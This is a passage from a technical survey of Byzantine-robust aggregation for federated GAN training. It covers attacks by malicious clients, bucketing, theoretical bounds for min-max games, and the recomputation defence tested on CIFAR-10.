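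Karimireddy and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained digit classifiers on MNIST. In one test, 20 honest clients held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 clients were malicious and copied one honest client's messages. The server cannot filter out this "mimic" attack by inspecting messages, because the copies are identical to honest messages. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

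| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Without attackers, models trained with the robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. A federated generator might similarly stop generating classes that few clients hold. Clipping, which caps each client's distance from an estimate of the average, did much better than the three robust rules, with 98.8% and 91.5% before bucketing.

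Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server randomly divides the clients into small groups, averages each group's updates, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the individual updates. However, one attacker corrupts its whole group's average. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of size $s$ can multiply the malicious share by $s$ in the worst case.

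No rule that relies only on the updates clients send can always tell attackers from honest clients, because an attacker can send exactly the update that an honest hospital with unusual patients would send.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of the clients, and let $\zeta^2$ limit the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. In the worst case, any algorithm leaves a squared gradient norm of at least order $\delta\zeta^2$, however long it trains.

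Karimireddy and colleagues also found an exception when one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero near the solution, so attackers stand out. Large classifiers often come close to meeting this condition, but an unconditional GAN cannot meet it if its clients hold different kinds of image. Even when the generator reproduces the pooled data exactly, a client with only cat images can still improve its discriminator by training it to reject lorries, so its gradient does not shrink to zero. A conditional GAN might meet the condition if clients differed only in which labels they held and each client requested generated images in the same proportions as its own labels. These points about GANs follow from the ideal discriminator, and Karimireddy and colleagues did not test them.

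### A game has weaker protection against small errors

Most theory of robust aggregation concerns training that minimises a single loss. There, as long as the error in the combined gradient is smaller than the gradient itself, the step still points in a direction that lowers the loss. A GAN instead seeks an equilibrium between two networks, and there may be no quantity that every good step reduces.

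*Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a game in which one player picks $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players follow their gradients at the same time, each step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so the point $(x,y)$ circles the equilibrium and slowly moves outwards. With a step size of 0.1, its distance from the equilibrium grows twelvefold in 500 steps.

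The extragradient method corrects this. The players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and use those gradients to step from where they started. In the same 500 steps, the distance shrinks to a twelfth. Tupitsa and colleagues note that having the players take turns, as GAN training usually does, also works well in practice.

Attackers can exploit this circling. Consider the slightly more stable game

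$$\min_x\max_y\; 0.05x^2 + xy - 0.05y^2 .$$

The combined gradient step now points mostly around the equilibrium, with only about a tenth of its length directed towards it. An outward error about a tenth as large as the gradient would cancel this inward movement. A robust rule that is accurate enough to minimise a loss may therefore be too inaccurate for a game.

### Guarantees for min-max training

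*Distributed Statistical Min-Max Learning in the Presence of Byzantine Agents* (Adibi, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal guarantee for games with malicious clients. Its method, Robust Distributed Extra-Gradient (RDEG), uses a type of trimmed mean in both steps of the extragradient method. For each parameter, the server splits the clients' values in half. It uses one half to choose a lower and an upper cut-off, moves any value in the other half that lies beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, and then averages that second half.

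With $M$ clients, a malicious share $\alpha$ and $T$ iterations, Adibi and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{D^2}{\eta T} + \tilde O\!\left(\sigma D\Big(\sqrt{\alpha}+\sqrt{1/M}\Big)\right).$$

The gap measures how much the two players could still gain by changing their choices, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. $D$ is the size of the region the parameters may occupy, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\sigma$ is the noise in the clients' gradients. Longer training removes the first term. Adding honest clients reduces the $1/M$ part, but the part due to attackers remains.

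The proof requires the fraction of malicious clients, $\alpha$, to be below 1/16, so a federation needs at least 17 clients to tolerate one attacker. The fraction the server trims at each end includes a term $8\alpha$, which reaches one half at $\alpha = 1/16$, where the two cut-offs meet. The proof also requires the number of clients, $M$, to be at least $48\log(16dT^2)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the larger network and $T$ is the number of iterations. For 50,000 iterations and a generator as large as the one Hardy and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, that means more than 1,800 clients, all with data from the same distribution.

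Tupitsa and colleagues relax several of these conditions. They put the parameters of both networks into one vector $x$ and the corresponding gradients into another, $F(x)$, with the sign of the discriminator's gradient reversed. At an equilibrium $x^*$, $F(x^*) = 0$. Their results hold for any rule that meets a general standard. Let $\bar y$ be the average of the honest updates, and let $\rho^2$ bound the expected squared distance between any two of them. A $(\delta,c)$-robust aggregator returns a $\hat y$ that satisfies

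$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat y-\bar y\rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

The error must therefore be small when there are few attackers or when the honest clients nearly agree, and zero when there are no attackers. The median, Krum and the geometric median fail this standard on their own, as the example with +1 and −1 shows, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that they meet it with bucketing. For the median, the error bound they proved also grows with the number of parameters.

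With $G$ honest clients and step size $\gamma$, the main bound for ordinary gradient steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x^T-x^*\rVert^2 \le \Big(1-\tfrac{\gamma\mu}{2}\Big)^{T}\lVert x^0-x^*\rVert^2 + \frac{2\gamma}{\mu}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{G}+A\Big) + \frac{A}{\mu^2}, \qquad A = 12\,c\,\delta\,(2\sigma^2+\zeta^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the strength of the pull towards the equilibrium, and $A$ is the contribution of the attackers, which is zero without them. The first term is the remaining effect of the starting error and fades with training. Smaller steps reduce the second term. The last term depends on neither training time nor step size, so it limits how close to the equilibrium the method is guaranteed to get. Larger batches reduce $\sigma^2$, the noise within each client, but not $\zeta^2$, the difference between clients.

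If clients computed exact gradients, the remaining distance would be at most proportional to $\sqrt{c\delta}\,\zeta/\mu$, which matches the lower bound by Karimireddy and colleagues in its dependence on $\delta$ and $\zeta$. This limit is large when the pull is weak, meaning $\mu$ is small. The more stable game above has $\mu = 0.1$, so the last term of the bound contains a factor of $1/\mu^2 = 100$.

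### Assumptions that GANs do not meet

Adibi and colleagues assume that the game is convex for one player and concave for the other. Tupitsa and colleagues assume a single equilibrium that pulls the parameters towards it from any point. Neither assumption holds for neural networks in general. For example, swapping two hidden units in a generator gives a different parameter vector that produces the same images, so an equilibrium is almost never unique.

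Both analyses also have clients send a gradient at every step, whereas FedGAN's clients take many steps before the server combines their networks. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, show that when clients take more than one local step with a constant step size, the averaged parameters generally don't settle at the true equilibrium, even without attackers or noise. This happens because local training draws each client towards its own equilibrium.

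Sun and Wei correct every local step by adding the difference between the global gradient and the client's own gradient, both measured at the start of the round. This restores the right equilibrium when all clients are honest. But the global gradient is an average of the clients' messages, so an attacker could presumably corrupt it too.

A coordinate-wise median of whole generators may take one parameter from one client and the next from another, and the result may not generate sensible samples. Krum avoids this by returning one client's complete generator, but the global generator then learns only from that client's data in that round.

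Recent theory has not closed these gaps. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for heterogeneous clients with malicious participants, but only for minimising a loss. *Federated Learning Resilient to Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2025) also addresses minimisation, and its training can reach the optimum only as the differences between clients disappear.

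Some recent work considers games. *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025) combines robust aggregation with a search for an equilibrium among groups of agents, but does not train GANs. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, study federated games in which honest clients' gradients are occasionally very large, which is a different problem from malicious clients.

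Shah and Ghosh wrote in August 2026 that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are less well understood in generative models than in classifiers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these rules or the geometric median on averaged GAN generators from clients with different data. Jin and Li tested a sign-voting rule with clients whose data also differed, and it failed on medical images.

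### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Tupitsa and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, two of them Byzantine. Each worker ran the Adam optimiser locally for one full update of its generator and discriminator, then sent the resulting change to the server. The server combined these changes using either the geometric median, with bucketing in pairs, or a plain mean protected by random recomputation.

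They ran each method without an attack and under three attacks:

- In label flipping, attackers train on wrong labels. This GAN had no class labels, so they presumably swapped "real" and "generated".
- In inner product manipulation, attackers send the average honest update multiplied by a negative number, which pulls the combined update backwards.
- In "a little is enough", attackers send the small, coordinated deviations described above.

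Training lasted 4,600 epochs, and Tupitsa and colleagues computed each FID from 50,000 generated images. They plot the FIDs over training but don't give the values in the text. Under attack, recomputation did better than the geometric median, most clearly against the "a little is enough" attack. Without an attack, the checks slowed training only slightly.

They ran each setting only once because of the computation required, so random variation could account for small differences between the curves. They called the benefits obvious, but they did not test an unprotected mean under attack, so the experiment cannot show how much the geometric median helped.

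The task was also difficult for the geometric median. When ten workers are paired at random and two are attackers, the attackers land in different pairs eight times out of nine. Two of the five pair averages are then corrupt, and this 40% share is not far below the 50% at which no robust rule can work.

Worker momentum might have helped in the GAN test. In a simpler test, Tupitsa and colleagues trained a digit classifier against an opponent that altered the images, with four attackers among 20 workers. Recomputation gave the lowest error, but the geometric median with worker momentum came close. The GAN test did not include this combination, although it used Adam, which has some momentum built in.

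### Why recomputation helps

Before training, the server gives all workers the random seeds that determine which data each worker will use at each step. After each step, it picks $m$ workers at random to repeat the previous calculations of $m$ others. Each checker loads the old model, draws the same data, and recomputes the update. If the two results differ, the server removes both workers, because it cannot tell which one sent the false result.

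Every mismatch removes at least one attacker and at most one honest worker. An attacker that falsely accuses an honest worker is removed along with that worker, so false accusations cannot increase the attackers' share.

The workers also compare the average update with their own. If the average is too far from what most of them computed, they all draw new data and try again. This limits how much damage an attacker can do before a check exposes the attacker.

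Even rare checks catch attackers quickly. With ten workers, two attackers and one check per step, an attacker has about a 9% chance of being checked by an honest worker at each step. If it cheats at every step, it lasts 11 steps on average. If the second attacker starts only after the first is removed, it lasts another eight on average. Together they would have corrupted about 19 steps out of many thousands, and six honest workers would remain.

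Recomputation probably has a large benefit against "a little is enough" because it checks whether an update is correct, so it catches small deviations as well as large ones. A robust rule judges whether an update is unusual, so a small deviation can pass every time. Recomputation also removes attackers permanently, whereas under the geometric median the same two attackers remain at every step.

Tupitsa and colleagues prove that training with recomputation can get as close to the equilibrium as desired without larger batches. They also show that the harm from attackers shrinks with the step size. The proof covers only the case where all workers have the same data.

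### Private data prevent a full check

Recomputation requires a second party to repeat a worker's step on the same data, which is possible for companies that share a public dataset but not for hospitals that federate to keep their scans private. Other defences based on duplicated work have the same limitation. *FAT* excluded one of them, DRACO, from its tests because it requires several clients to hold copies of the same data.

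Even if a hospital let another party repeat its work, the check would verify the calculation but not the data. Jin and Li's malicious client trained correctly on images with a patch, so a checker with the same images would get the same result. The same applies to a client that labels its 3s as 2s, unless the checker has the correct labels. The checker has them in Tupitsa and colleagues' experiment, so recomputation can expose label flipping there.

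A server can check part of a GAN's training without private data because the generator's gradient does not use real images directly. In MD-GAN, a client's feedback depends only on its discriminator and the images that the server generated. If the client also sent its discriminator, the server could recompute the feedback exactly. It would then catch a client that gives honest scores in DFG's probe but sends reversed feedback.

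Nobody seems to have tried this. The client would have to send the server a new copy of its discriminator after every update, which would greatly increase communication. Doing so would also reveal a network trained directly on the client's private images, which Jin and Li's design avoids. Even then, the server could not tell whether the client had trained the discriminator on genuine data.
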